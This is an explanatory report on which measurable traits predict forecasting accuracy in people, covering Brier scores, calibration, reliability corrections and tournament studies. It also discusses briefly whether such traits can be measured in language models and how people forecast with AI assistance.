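# Traits that predict good judgment in people, and whether they can be measured in AI models

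## What good judgment means here and how a test of it is judged

In everyday speech, good judgment covers everything from reading people to choosing a career. Psychologists who study it quantitatively have mostly narrowed it to the ability to give accurate probabilities for uncertain events, which is what the term means in this report. They measure it in forecasting tournaments, where people assign probabilities to possible future events and organisers score their answers once the outcomes are known. Since 2011, these tournaments have produced enough data to study which measurable traits, such as intelligence or open-mindedness, correlate with accuracy. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer similar forecasting questions, and researchers have begun to ask whether they can measure the same traits, or counterparts to them, in these models.

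### Why forecasting, and what it leaves out

One tournament question, released on 8 November 2011, asked whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through 31 January 2012. A forecaster who answered 80% had given a definite probability that anyone could compare with the outcome twelve weeks later. Much professional judgment can't be checked this way. Mellers, Stone and colleagues pointed out in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) that intelligence analysts often forecast in words too vague to score, so they get little feedback on who was right. The researchers followed 743 people over two years and 199 questions in a tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence community. The number of questions matters because events with a true probability of 80% fail to happen one time in five, so only a long run of answers separates skill from luck.

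Besides accurate probabilities, good judgment requires choosing goals, weighing one person's interests against another's and deciding which problems deserve work. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which describes a benchmark that poses forecasting questions to language models, calls forecasts "essential inputs into informed decision-making". But a 30% chance that a dam will fail does not settle whether to evacuate the valley. Mellers and colleagues point out that an analyst who fears a missed attack more than a false alarm will lean towards warning, while the standard scoring rule treats the two errors alike.

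Judgment also includes finding the right question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* describes trial runs in which AI systems drafted forecasting questions that had ambiguous terms or presupposed data that did not exist. Its observation that no benchmark measures this skill is fair, though Good Judgment sells forecasts by skilled humans and so has an interest in finding such gaps.

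### The Brier score

The standard score goes back to Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In its simplest form, take the probability *p* that the forecaster gave and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the gap:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. On this version the scale runs from 0 to 1.

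The original version runs from 0 to 2. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared gaps for all possible answers, "no rain" as well as "rain". On a yes-or-no question the two gaps are the same size, so the total is double the score for one answer alone. Much of the psychological literature on forecasting tournaments, including the work of Mellers and colleagues, uses Brier's doubled scale, whereas ForecastBench uses the single one. A score of 0.20 is therefore very good on the doubled scale but mediocre on the single one. Halving converts the doubled scale to the single one only for yes-or-no questions. On Brier's version, a forecaster who divides the probability equally scores 0.5 when there are two possible answers and 0.67 when there are three.

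*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, 2026) proposes a third way to write the same result, the Brier Index. It equals (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, with the Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale. Higher is better, and the ForecastBench leaderboard now shows it first.

| Forecast and outcome | Brier, 0 to 1 | Brier, 0 to 2 | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, and it happens | 0 | 0 | 100% |
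| 75%, and it happens | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 75% |
| 50%, either way | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 75%, and it does not happen | 0.5625 | 1.125 | 25% |
| 100%, and it does not happen | 1 | 2 | 0% |

The Index differs from the percentage of correct answers. Someone who gives a 51% chance to everything that happens and a 49% chance to everything that does not is on the right side of 50% every time, but gets an Index of 51%.

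Brier wanted a score that encourages honest forecasts, and squaring the gap between forecast and outcome does this. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 100%, it is 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30, which is worse. If the gap were not squared, her expected score would be 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for the exaggeration, so exaggerating would give her the better score. With squaring, a forecaster who believes *p* and reports *f* can expect a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)², which is lowest when *f* equals *p*. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. On a single question, the Brier Index is 100% minus the unsquared gap, so it is better suited to reading results than to rewarding individual answers. Brier's rule does not resolve an older complaint,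 which he repeats at the start of his paper, that the forecasts with the best scores may not be the most useful.

Researchers very often adjust scores for question difficulty, because tournament participants usually choose which questions to answer, and a person who chooses easy ones will get a low score without much skill. Mellers and colleagues standardize each person's score on a question by subtracting the average score on that question, then dividing by the spread of scores on it. A standardized Brier score of 0 is average for the group, and negative scores are better than average.

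### Calibration and discrimination

Two forecasters can both be honest and unbiased while one is far more useful than the other. For example, forecasters A and B might each estimate the probability of the same 100 events, 30 of which happen. A says 30% every time. B says 60% for 40 of the events, 24 of which happen, and 10% for the other 60, 6 of which happen.

Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Things to which B gives 60% happen 60% of the time, and things to which A gives 30% happen 30% of the time. But A has told nobody which events to expect. B has discrimination, the habit of giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. On the 0-to-1 scale A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.15. (Brier's paper contains A's twin, a forecaster who says 0.3 every day when it rains on three days in ten and who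 scores 0.42 on the doubled scale.)

Now add Forecaster C, who sorts the questions exactly as B does but is overconfident and says 90% where B says 60%. C's score is 0.186. That is worse than B and still better than A, even though A's calibration is flawless and C's is poor. The arithmetic behind this is a split of the Brier score that Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out and extend:

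Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. It is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the overall rate of events as the forecast, and here that score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster gave and how often the events given those probabilities happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall rate.

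| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.21 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.036 | 0.06 | 0.186 |

C's fault is also easier to repair than A's. Given a long enough record, an analyst can read every "90%" from C as 60% and recover B's score. A's forecasts can't be corrected this way. The weather-forecasting specialists Zhu and Ebert say that, in general, statistical correction can fix calibration after the fact but cannot add discrimination.

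The split between calibration and discrimination is harder to interpret in forecasting tournaments, which mix different kinds of questions, than in weather forecasting. "Rain" means the same thing every day, but "yes" on a question about Syria and "yes" on a question about Greek debt refer to unrelated events. Rewording "Will Assad stay?" as "Will Assad go?" doesn't change the Brier score, but it does change the overall rate of "yes", and therefore the calibration and discrimination figures. Merkle and Hartman address this by averaging over many ways of labelling the answers.

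### Correlation, reliability and range

Most of the evidence linking traits to accuracy consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two measures follow a straight line together. Its square is the variance explained, the share of the differences in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. Mellers and colleagues found a correlation of −0.23 between standardized Brier scores and Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles that psychologists use to test fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). Lower Brier scores are better, so the negative correlation means that people who did better on the puzzles tended to be more accurate. The variance explained is about 5%. If both measures follow bell curves, a person in the top half on the puzzles has roughly a 57% chance of being in the top half on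 accuracy. This is little help in choosing between two people, but it would be of some use across hundreds of applicants.

Taking two measures from the same answers can easily inflate the correlation between them. To avoid this, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, randomly split each person's questions into two halves. They used data on 515 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, the research team to which Mellers and colleagues belonged. Ignoring signs, discrimination correlated 0.71 with accuracy on the same half and 0.57 with accuracy on the other half, while calibration error correlated 0.51 and 0.36. The same-half correlations are partly arithmetic, because discrimination and calibration are components of the Brier score. The correlations across halves are a fairer test, and discrimination was still more strongly related to accuracy than calibration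 error was. Most of these forecasters were reasonably well calibrated, and the best differed from the rest mainly in how well they told likely events from unlikely ones.

Every test also contains noise. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how consistently a test measures something, and a common estimate of it, Cronbach's alpha, depends on how well the test's items agree with one another. (Meteorologists often use "reliability" to mean calibration instead.) In the data of Mellers and colleagues, alpha was 0.71 for Raven's matrices and 0.88 for the Brier scores. The 0.88 is evidence that accuracy was not mostly luck, since luck would not make a person's results consistent across questions. A three-item test of numeracy, or skill with numbers and proportions, had an alpha of only 0.11. Its items were so easy that between 86% and 93% of participants got each one right, so the test barely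 distinguished between participants.

Noise drags correlations towards zero, which is why Atanasov and Himmelstein expect a study that scores people on 100 questions to find a larger correlation with IQ than the same study would find with 30. Psychologists have a formula for estimating what the correlation would be if both measures were free of noise:

corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

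For Raven's matrices, this gives 0.23 / √(0.71 × 0.88) = 0.29, leaving out the minus sign. Numeracy, the worst test in the battery, had an observed correlation with accuracy of only 0.09, but its corrected correlation is 0.09 / √(0.11 × 0.88), which is also 0.29. The correction therefore makes numeracy look as good as Raven's matrices, the best of the intelligence tests.

The numeracy figure deserves little trust. With 743 participants, chance alone could put the true value of that 0.09 anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.16, which the correction widens to roughly 0.06 to 0.5. That range doesn't account for any uncertainty in the 0.11 itself. A large correction mostly means that the test was poor. Even a sound correction is an estimate about the underlying abilities, so an organiser who wants to pick forecasters with Raven's matrices has to use the uncorrected 0.23.

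How well a trait appears to predict accuracy also depends on who takes the test. Atanasov and Himmelstein imagine a tournament that admits only people with an IQ above 140. IQ would probably correlate only weakly with accuracy there because the entrants hardly differ in IQ, but that would not mean intelligence is irrelevant to forecasting. This effect is called range restriction, and real tournaments have it to a milder degree. Mellers and colleagues required a bachelor's degree, and their participants averaged 2.10 out of 3 on the Cognitive Reflection Test (short problems with a tempting wrong answer), compared with 2.18 for MIT students.

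This can be corrected for too. If Raven scores were spread one and a half times as widely in the general population as among the participants, the usual formula would raise the correlation from 0.23 to about 0.33. The formula assumes that the same straight line continues outside the range the researchers observed, and it requires population figures that tournament organisers often lack. A sample that ranges from careless people to experts can cause the opposite error, making a trait look more important than it is within any group an employer would consider.

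### What a test measures

A test can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Intelligence and open-mindedness are constructs, which researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from test scores. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure, and theorists still dispute what it takes to establish it. For example, Mellers and colleagues noticed that people who spent longer on Raven's matrices, a set of puzzles used to measure intelligence, also tended to forecast better, so patience may account for some of what looks like intelligence.

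Criterion validity is the degree to which a test score correlates with the outcome of interest, here forecasting accuracy. A test can have it even if people disagree about what the test measures. For example, Raven's matrices would still predict accuracy if they did so by measuring patience rather than reasoning.

Convergent validity means that tests of the same construct correlate. Mellers and colleagues treated Raven's matrices and the Cognitive Reflection Test as measures of intelligence, and the two correlated at 0.38 in the tournament data. Discriminant validity means that tests of different constructs correlate less. Raven's matrices correlated at 0.05 and 0.08 with two tests of political knowledge.

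Developers of AI benchmarks have been slower to run such checks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. Even an argument that the tasks resembled real work could count as evidence.

Even criterion validity depends on how researchers define the criterion. In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) rescored four years of data from the same US tournament, with 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. Training in probability and work in teams were both associated with slightly better accuracy on the ordinary Brier score, averaged over the days when a person had a forecast in place. But that score lets people wait until the news has made a question easy. Schuler and colleagues prefer a score that counts late errors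 more heavily and treats a day without a forecast as a blind guess. Both associations disappeared on that score. The treatment of days without a forecast probably matters more than the weighting, because a version that penalized those days but weighted all days equally gave almost the same results.

Whether training "improves judgment" thus depends partly on whether judgment includes turning up early. Likewise, a correlation between any trait and good judgment, in people or in language models, means little until we know what the researchers measured, in whom, and against which outcome.

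## Traits measured before people forecast: intelligence, open-mindedness, numeracy and knowledge

A test taken beforehand can predict forecasting accuracy only if accuracy isn't mostly luck. The evidence on traits therefore depends on whether the same people keep forecasting well.

Mellers and colleagues used their two-year tournament to test whether early success reflected skill or luck. After the first 25 questions had closed, when the average participant had tried only 15, they picked the 100 forecasters with the best scores and the 100 with the worst, and followed both groups over the remaining 174 questions. The early leaders stayed ahead by an average of 0.54 on the standardized Brier score. If their lead had been due to luck alone, it would have disappeared almost at once. People who did well on questions about one region of the world also tended to do well on other regions, and those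 who did well on short questions tended to do well on long ones.

Some of this consistency comes from the setting, because the researchers randomly assigned some participants to teams or to training, and both improved accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein excluded the effect of teams by studying 515 forecasters who worked alone. Accuracy on a random half of a person's questions correlated 0.74 with accuracy on the other half, but the correlation from one season to the next was only about 0.45. Skill lasts, but part of what looks like skill within a season doesn't carry over, perhaps because people's free time and interest in the topics change. A psychological test is unlikely to predict next year's accuracy better than this year's accuracy does.

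### The test battery

Entrants to the tournament first spent about two hours on tests. They were mostly American (76%) and male (83%), with an average age of 36, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. Of the 1,593 people who started the first year, the trait results cover the 743 who took part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts, so they describe persistent, well-educated volunteers. The main analysis leaves out the top 2% of first-year forecasters, whom the project had moved into elite teams, but including them did not change the results.

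Four of the tests related to intelligence. Participants attempted 12 of Raven's pattern puzzles and got 8.56 right on average, compared with 7.07 for a sample of first-year students at the University of Toronto. They also took the three-item Cognitive Reflection Test and a four-item extension of it. The extension included logical traps, such as whether it follows that roses are flowers if all flowers have petals and roses have petals. It doesn't, because other things might have petals too. The fourth was the short numeracy test.

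Participants completed two questionnaires on thinking style. One measured actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view, by asking them to rate their agreement with seven statements. The other measured need for closure, a wish to reach conclusions quickly and an aversion to ambiguity. Before each season, participants also took a true-or-false test of political knowledge, with items such as whether Armenia and Azerbaijan had formally settled their border dispute.

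The table gives each test's correlation with the standardized Brier score. Negative numbers mean that people with higher test scores tended to be more accurate. The last column corrects these correlations for noise, as in the previous section, using each test's reliability and a reliability of 0.88 for the Brier scores.

| Test | Items | Reliability | Correlation | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
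| Raven's matrices | 12 | 0.71 | −0.23 | −0.29 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 3 | 0.55 | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| Extended Cognitive Reflection Test | 4 | 0.70 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Numeracy | 3 | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.29 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 7 | 0.65 | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Need for closure | 11 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Political knowledge, year 1 | 35 | 0.53 | −0.18 | −0.26 |
| Political knowledge, year 2 | 50 | 0.64 | −0.20 | −0.27 |

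Political knowledge predicted accuracy nearly as well as Raven's matrices did. (The article's correlation table shows that 0.59 is the correlation between the two knowledge tests, though its text also gives that figure for knowledge and accuracy.) Knowledge could have helped with one tournament question, which asked whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. A forecaster who knew the institution would have known how many ways there were to delay a vote, and so might not have expected a quick yes just because most members were in favour.

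Knowledge is also the trait for which cause and effect are hardest to separate. By the time participants took the second test, they had spent a season forecasting world events, and the most motivated had presumably learned the most. Mellers and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

The researchers then combined the intelligence tests into one score and the knowledge tests into another. Each combined score correlated −0.22 with the Brier score. Intelligence and knowledge were almost unrelated in this sample, so together they explain about 0.22² + 0.22² = 0.097 of the variance in Brier scores, which corresponds to a multiple correlation of √0.097 = 0.31. Mellers and colleagues report the same multiple correlation for intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together, so open-mindedness added very little to the other two.

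Together, the three traits explain about a tenth of the differences in accuracy. If the scores follow bell curves, a person in the top half on the combined tests has about a 60% chance of being in the top half on accuracy, compared with 57% using Raven's matrices alone. The tenth and the 60% are slight overestimates, because the researchers calculated the correlation behind them, 0.31, on the same people they used to choose the tests' weights.

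The link with intelligence also faded over time. Raven scores correlated −0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and −0.10 on the last 50, a larger drop than chance would easily produce. Mellers and colleagues had reasoned beforehand that the correlation should hold steady if intelligence limits expertise, and shrink if practice can make up for lower intelligence. The result favours the practice explanation, at least among people who are all fairly intelligent. But the last 50 questions were different from the first 50, and if they separated good from bad forecasters less cleanly, every correlation would have shrunk.

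### Numeracy

The corrected figure for numeracy matches the one for Raven's matrices, but the numeracy test was far too easy for these participants. If mistakes on different items were unrelated, as a reliability of 0.11 roughly implies, about 74% of participants (0.93 × 0.92 × 0.86) had a perfect score. The test could not rank those people, and most of the others scored lower because of a single mistake.

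The correction is also very sensitive to errors in the reliability estimate when reliability is close to zero. If the true reliability were 0.05 instead of 0.11, the corrected correlation would be −0.43. If it were 0.20, the corrected correlation would be −0.21. Errors of that size are quite possible with a three-item test. For Raven's matrices, the corrected correlation stays between −0.28 and −0.30 if the reliability is 0.05 higher or lower.

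A harder test is a better approach. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) gave two groups of forecasters the Berlin Numeracy Test, which has four problems in statistics and probability. Its reliability was 0.70 in the first season and 0.66 in the second. Its correlations with accuracy were −0.15 and −0.28, with signs reversed to match the table above.

These figures can also be corrected, with less risk. The correlation between accuracy in the first and second half of each season implies a reliability of roughly 0.53 for the first group's accuracy scores and 0.70 for the second group's. Correcting for this gives correlations of about −0.25 and −0.41. The −0.29 from the easy test was therefore in a plausible range, though the easy test alone was not enough to establish that.

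These results don't show whether numeracy is a separate trait. In the second group, a test in which people completed number sequences predicted accuracy about as well as the Berlin test, at −0.30. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that tests of numeracy, number sequences, cognitive reflection and pattern puzzles seem to reflect one underlying ability. People who do well on the Berlin test may forecast well because they are skilled with probabilities or because they reason well in general.

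### Volunteers and paid workers

Himmelstein and colleagues used data from a later tournament run by the same US research agency. The first season had 188 questions and 326 unpaid volunteers. The second had 398 questions and 547 people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. This second group matters because most research on forecasting skill comes from people who enter tournaments for fun. Only 11% of the paid workers had a bachelor's degree, which the earlier tournament had required.

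| Measure | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Number sequences | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| Berlin Numeracy Test | −0.15 | −0.28 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | −0.20 | not given |
| Pattern puzzles | −0.15 | not given |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Political knowledge | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Education | −0.13 | 0.03 |

The reasoning tests predicted accuracy in both groups, but more strongly among the paid workers. One likely reason is that the paid workers' accuracy was measured with less noise, because they had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session and answered 55 questions on average, whereas the average volunteer answered 14. The corrected figures for the Berlin test suggest that noise doesn't explain the whole difference, but the gap between −0.15 and −0.28 is itself close to the limit of what chance could produce.

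The zero correlation for open-mindedness among paid workers is only weak evidence of a failed replication, because the questionnaire's reliability was 0.24 in that group, compared with 0.64 among volunteers. If the true correlation were −0.13, the corrected figure from Mellers and colleagues, a questionnaire this unreliable would produce a correlation of only about −0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 547.

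The short version of the political knowledge quiz that the paid workers took had a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0, yet scores on it still correlated −0.10 with accuracy. Alpha reflects how well a test's items agree with one another, and items on topics as different as Indian investment law and African elections may not agree even if each one measures a little useful knowledge. The correction for noise can't be applied to this quiz because it would mean dividing by zero.

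### When a track record takes over

Traits are most useful before a forecaster has any results. Himmelstein and colleagues call this lack of results the cold start problem. To measure how long it lasts, they predicted accuracy on later questions from traits, past performance and demographic details. In both seasons they studied, past performance had become the most important predictor by the time 20 questions had resolved.

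"Past performance" included both how accurate people had been and how many forecasts they had made. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts predicted later accuracy better than past accuracy did until about 40 questions had resolved, partly because it reflects how often people revised their answers. Past accuracy was the better predictor from the start among the paid workers, whose activity varied less.

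The researchers then tested their predictions on questions they had held back. Here higher numbers mean better predictions. They calculated the track records using item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each person's ability together with each question's difficulty and informativeness.

| Information used | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Traits alone | 0.22 | 0.21 |
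| Track record alone | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Adding traits to a well-measured track record did not improve predictions of later accuracy. A simple average of the volunteers' past scores, which did not adjust for when they had made their forecasts, was a weaker predictor. It correlated only 0.28 with later accuracy, compared with 0.22 for traits alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

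Traits were also more useful for weighting a crowd's forecasts than the modest correlations suggest. An unweighted average of the volunteers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.271 on the doubled scale. Giving more weight to people with better trait scores improved it to 0.239, and the best method based on track records improved it to 0.238. Among the paid workers, weighting by traits helped much less, improving the score from 0.339 to 0.331, while track records brought it down to 0.324 or slightly less. An organiser with a hundred applicants and no forecasting results yet could reasonably use trait tests, then stop relying on them within a few months.

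### The wider evidence

Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 correlations between forecasting accuracy and possible indicators of skill from 16 manuscripts. The median absolute correlation was 0.23, or 0.20 excluding measures based on past accuracy. Past accuracy was the best predictor, followed by how close a person's forecasts were to the crowd's, how people behaved while forecasting, traits such as intelligence and thinking style, and finally expertise.

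Their ranking is a rough guide. Many of the 89 correlations come from the same few tournaments, so they are not independent, and the studies scored accuracy in different ways. Atanasov and Himmelstein therefore did not combine the correlations in a formal meta-analysis. Instead, they recalculated several of the measures on their 515 solo forecasters, which allows a fairer comparison.

In that analysis, a combined intelligence score correlated −0.27 with the Brier score. Using only the tests that are free to download gave −0.28, so the commercial ones added nothing. Political knowledge and open-mindedness each correlated −0.10. Neither an advanced degree (0.01) nor self-rated expertise (0.00) made a difference. Conscientiousness, the personality trait most consistently linked to performance at work, correlated 0.13, so people who described themselves as more organised and hard-working forecast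 slightly worse.

The contrast between knowledge tests and credentials fits older evidence. The economist Kay summarises a study of political experts by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who later helped lead the Good Judgment Project. People who knew about as much as a diligent newspaper reader did much better than undergraduates who had only a one-page summary of the issues, but specialists did little better than the newspaper readers. This suggests that knowledge helps up to a point, and that a current affairs test may be a better measure of that knowledge than a job title.

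### Foxes and hedgehogs

The best-known finding about forecasters' traits comes from the same study. Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts, according to a summary of his talk by the Long Now Foundation (2007). Neither political leaning nor optimism made a difference to accuracy. Accuracy was related to whether experts were "hedgehogs", who explain the world through one big idea, or "foxes", who combine many smaller ones, a distinction Isaiah Berlin had made famous. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes this difference in thinking style as the strongest correlate of accuracy in the data. Atanasov and Himmelstein put the correlation between foxlike thinking and good calibration at 0.30 in their text and 0.35 in their table.

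The Good Judgment Project found a much weaker relationship. Mellers and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between hedgehog-like answers and the Brier score, which is in the expected direction but which they do not count as significant. They do count the 0.10 for open-mindedness as significant, so the distinction shouldn't be given too much weight. With two more years of data and a ten-item scale, Atanasov and Himmelstein found a correlation of 0.08.

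The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Tetlock's correlation is with calibration, while the later ones are with overall accuracy, which depends more on discrimination. Tetlock also studied professional experts, many of whom had grand theories to defend, whereas the later tournament attracted volunteers who wanted to be scored. The later scale also had a reliability of only 0.31, but correcting for this would raise the correlation of 0.08 only to about 0.16, so the poor scale can't explain the whole difference.

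Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest another reason. Once a measure becomes famous, people know which answer makes them look good, and many volunteers for a forecasting tournament would have heard that foxes forecast better. This is plausible, but participants in the study by Mellers and colleagues rated themselves slightly closer to the hedgehog end on average, which is not what people trying to look good would do. However, the article reports scores of up to 6 on what it calls a five-point scale, so it is unclear how the researchers coded the answers.

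### Why questionnaires predict less, and the case for open-mindedness

Wanting to be open-minded can raise a person's score on a questionnaire about thinking style, unlike on Raven's puzzles, which have correct answers. The questionnaire for actively open-minded thinking has a further limitation. UBC Sauder's *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)* makes explicit that the scale assesses whether people believe such thinking is good, so someone can sincerely agree that people should revise their beliefs in response to evidence and still not do it.

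Nearly everyone in the tournament did agree. The average score was 5.91 out of 7, and most people were within about half a point of it. Because these well-educated volunteers gave such similar answers, there was little room for a correlation with anything, so the −0.10 probably understates how much open-mindedness matters. The same explanation doesn't work for need for closure, which predicted nothing even though its average score was near the middle of the scale.

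Mellers and colleagues cite stronger evidence for open-mindedness from laboratory experiments by Haran, Ritov and Mellers. In the first experiment, 183 people saw dozens of objects on a screen for four seconds at a time and judged which type was most common. They could look again as often as they liked. People with higher open-mindedness scores looked more often and were more accurate. Need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking), grit and a tendency to hold out for the best option predicted neither how often people looked nor how accurate they were.

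In the second experiment, the researchers gave people a fixed number of looks (two, five or eight), and open-mindedness no longer predicted accuracy. This suggests that open-minded people had done better by gathering more information rather than by using it better.

The third experiment was closer to forecasting. Two hundred people predicted the winners of ten American football games from a past season and could request up to ten facts about each. People who were more open-minded asked for more facts and did better on the six games that the stronger team won. On the four upsets they did no better, and possibly slightly worse, because the facts favored the losing team. Nobody can know in advance which games will be upsets, so the overall benefit depends on how often the available information is a good guide.

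If open-mindedness works in this way, it should help most in a tournament, where people can research a question for weeks. But in Mellers and colleagues' data, open-mindedness scores were almost unrelated to how long people deliberated or how often they revised their forecasts (both correlations were 0.05). Either the willingness to take another look at a screen doesn't carry over to months of reading the news, or it does and a questionnaire on which nearly everyone scores highly can't detect it. Recording how much evidence people look for would test this more directly.

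### Forecasting with an AI

All of these studies measured people whose forecasts were their own work. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) examines whether the same traits matter when people can consult a language model. This pilot study recruited people in Berkeley, California, and included 77 of them in its main analysis. They worked in teams of three, and each person gave their own probabilities for ten questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money on events. Fourteen of the 26 teams could use one of four language models, which ranged from small open models to Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

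Among the 35 people without AI, intelligence, perspective-taking and curiosity each correlated about −0.45 with the Brier score. Intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong, correlated −0.66. Among the 42 people with AI, the correlation for intelligence was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero, but perspective-taking still predicted accuracy, with a correlation of −0.32. Ming concludes that the model gives everyone a minimum level of accuracy, and that accuracy above that level depends on how well a person works with the model.

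This would make sense if most people copied the model's answer, because their scores would then depend on the model they were given and hardly at all on their own ability. But the groups are too small to establish the pattern. With 35 people, a correlation of −0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.14 to −0.68, and with 42 people, −0.10 is compatible with anything from −0.39 to 0.21. Both ranges include the −0.23 that Mellers and colleagues found for Raven's matrices, and the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant. Teammates also discussed the questions with one another, so there is even less independent evidence than the group sizes imply.

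Ming also sorted the people who used AI into three groups after seeing how they had worked. The 24 "Automators" adopted the model's answer and added little reasoning, the 9 "Validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and the 9 "Cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with the model. The Cyborgs had a Brier score of 0.038 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.104 for the Automators, 0.317 for the Validators and 0.147 for people without AI. The models alone averaged 0.055. The Cyborgs also scored far higher on humility and curiosity.

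Such differences are hard to interpret because people were sorted by style after the fact, not assigned a style beforehand. The Cyborgs may have done well because of their traits, their method, the model their team had or the questions it drew. The scores of the people without AI also varied surprisingly little. Each person had answered only ten questions, so luck alone would normally spread the scores much further apart. One participant had a negative Brier score, which is impossible for a squared error, and Ming excluded that person. Ming presents the work as a source of hypotheses and is preparing a larger replication, with the styles defined in advance.

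## What accurate forecasters do, and what training changes

Tournament websites record how people work as well as what they predict, and these records predict accuracy better than the tests people take beforehand. In their two-year study, Mellers and colleagues counted how many forecasts each person made per question, including the first. The average was only 1.58, so most people seldom returned to a question. Those who returned more often were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.49 between forecasts per question and the standardized Brier score, where lower is better. The time people spent on a question before answering, recorded only in the second year, had a correlation of −0.30 with the score. The number of questions a person attempted had almost no correlation with it (0.07).

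| Information used | Multiple correlation with accuracy | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | 0.31 | 10% |
| Training and teams | 0.34 | 12% |
| Traits, training and teams | 0.45 | 20% |
| Updating and deliberation time | 0.54 | 29% |
| All of these | 0.64 | 41% |

The two behaviours alone predicted accuracy better than traits, training and teams combined. All these figures, like the 0.31 for traits, are slight overestimates. A bigger problem is that updating often and scoring well are partly the same thing.

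### Later forecasts are easier

People who forecast later have more information. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) compared the scores of forecasts made at different times in the same tournament. In the first year, the average score of untrained people working alone improved from 0.44 on the doubled Brier scale in a question's first week to 0.31 in its last. Anyone who returns to a question gets some of that improvement, whether or not they reason well.

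Forecasters can often update an estimate without reading the news, just because time has passed. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) classified the questions from all four years of the tournament and found that 73% involved a deadline and ended with the status quo intact. Suppose a forecaster gives a leader a 20% chance of losing office within four months, with the risk spread evenly over that time. If the leader is still in office after three months, the chance of losing office in the last month is about 5%.

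Mellers and colleagues checked for this by scoring only each person's first forecast on a question. The effect of updating disappeared, while the effects of deliberation time, traits, training and teams remained. When they scored only the last forecasts, the effect of updating grew. Frequent updaters therefore ended up with better forecasts because they kept updating, not because they started with better ones.

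Atanasov and colleagues also estimated how much of frequent updaters' advantage remains after controlling for timing. Forecasts improved by 0.73 on the standardized Brier score between a question's opening and closing days. After controlling for how far along the question was and whether a forecast was a person's first, second or later one, people who updated often on other questions were ahead by only 0.11.

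An organisation that needs current forecasts should still value people who keep theirs up to date. But the −0.49 is poor evidence that these people would draw better conclusions than others from the same information. Deliberation time doesn't have this timing problem, but its link with accuracy may partly reflect teamwork, because people in teams deliberated longer and were also more accurate. The coefficient for deliberation time was −0.13 in an analysis that controlled for teams and the other predictors.

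### How often people update, and how far

The size of a person's revisions turned out to be at least as informative as their number. Atanasov and colleagues had more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions, and based their main analysis on 515 people who worked alone and had revised a forecast on at least ten questions. They measured three habits separately. Take a forecaster who starts at 25%, later re-enters 25%, then goes up to 45% and finally down to 9%:

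- Her update frequency is 3, which counts the first forecast but not the re-entered one.
- Her update size is 28 percentage points, the average of a 20-point and a 36-point move.
- Her reaffirmation rate is 25%, because one of her four entries repeated the one before.

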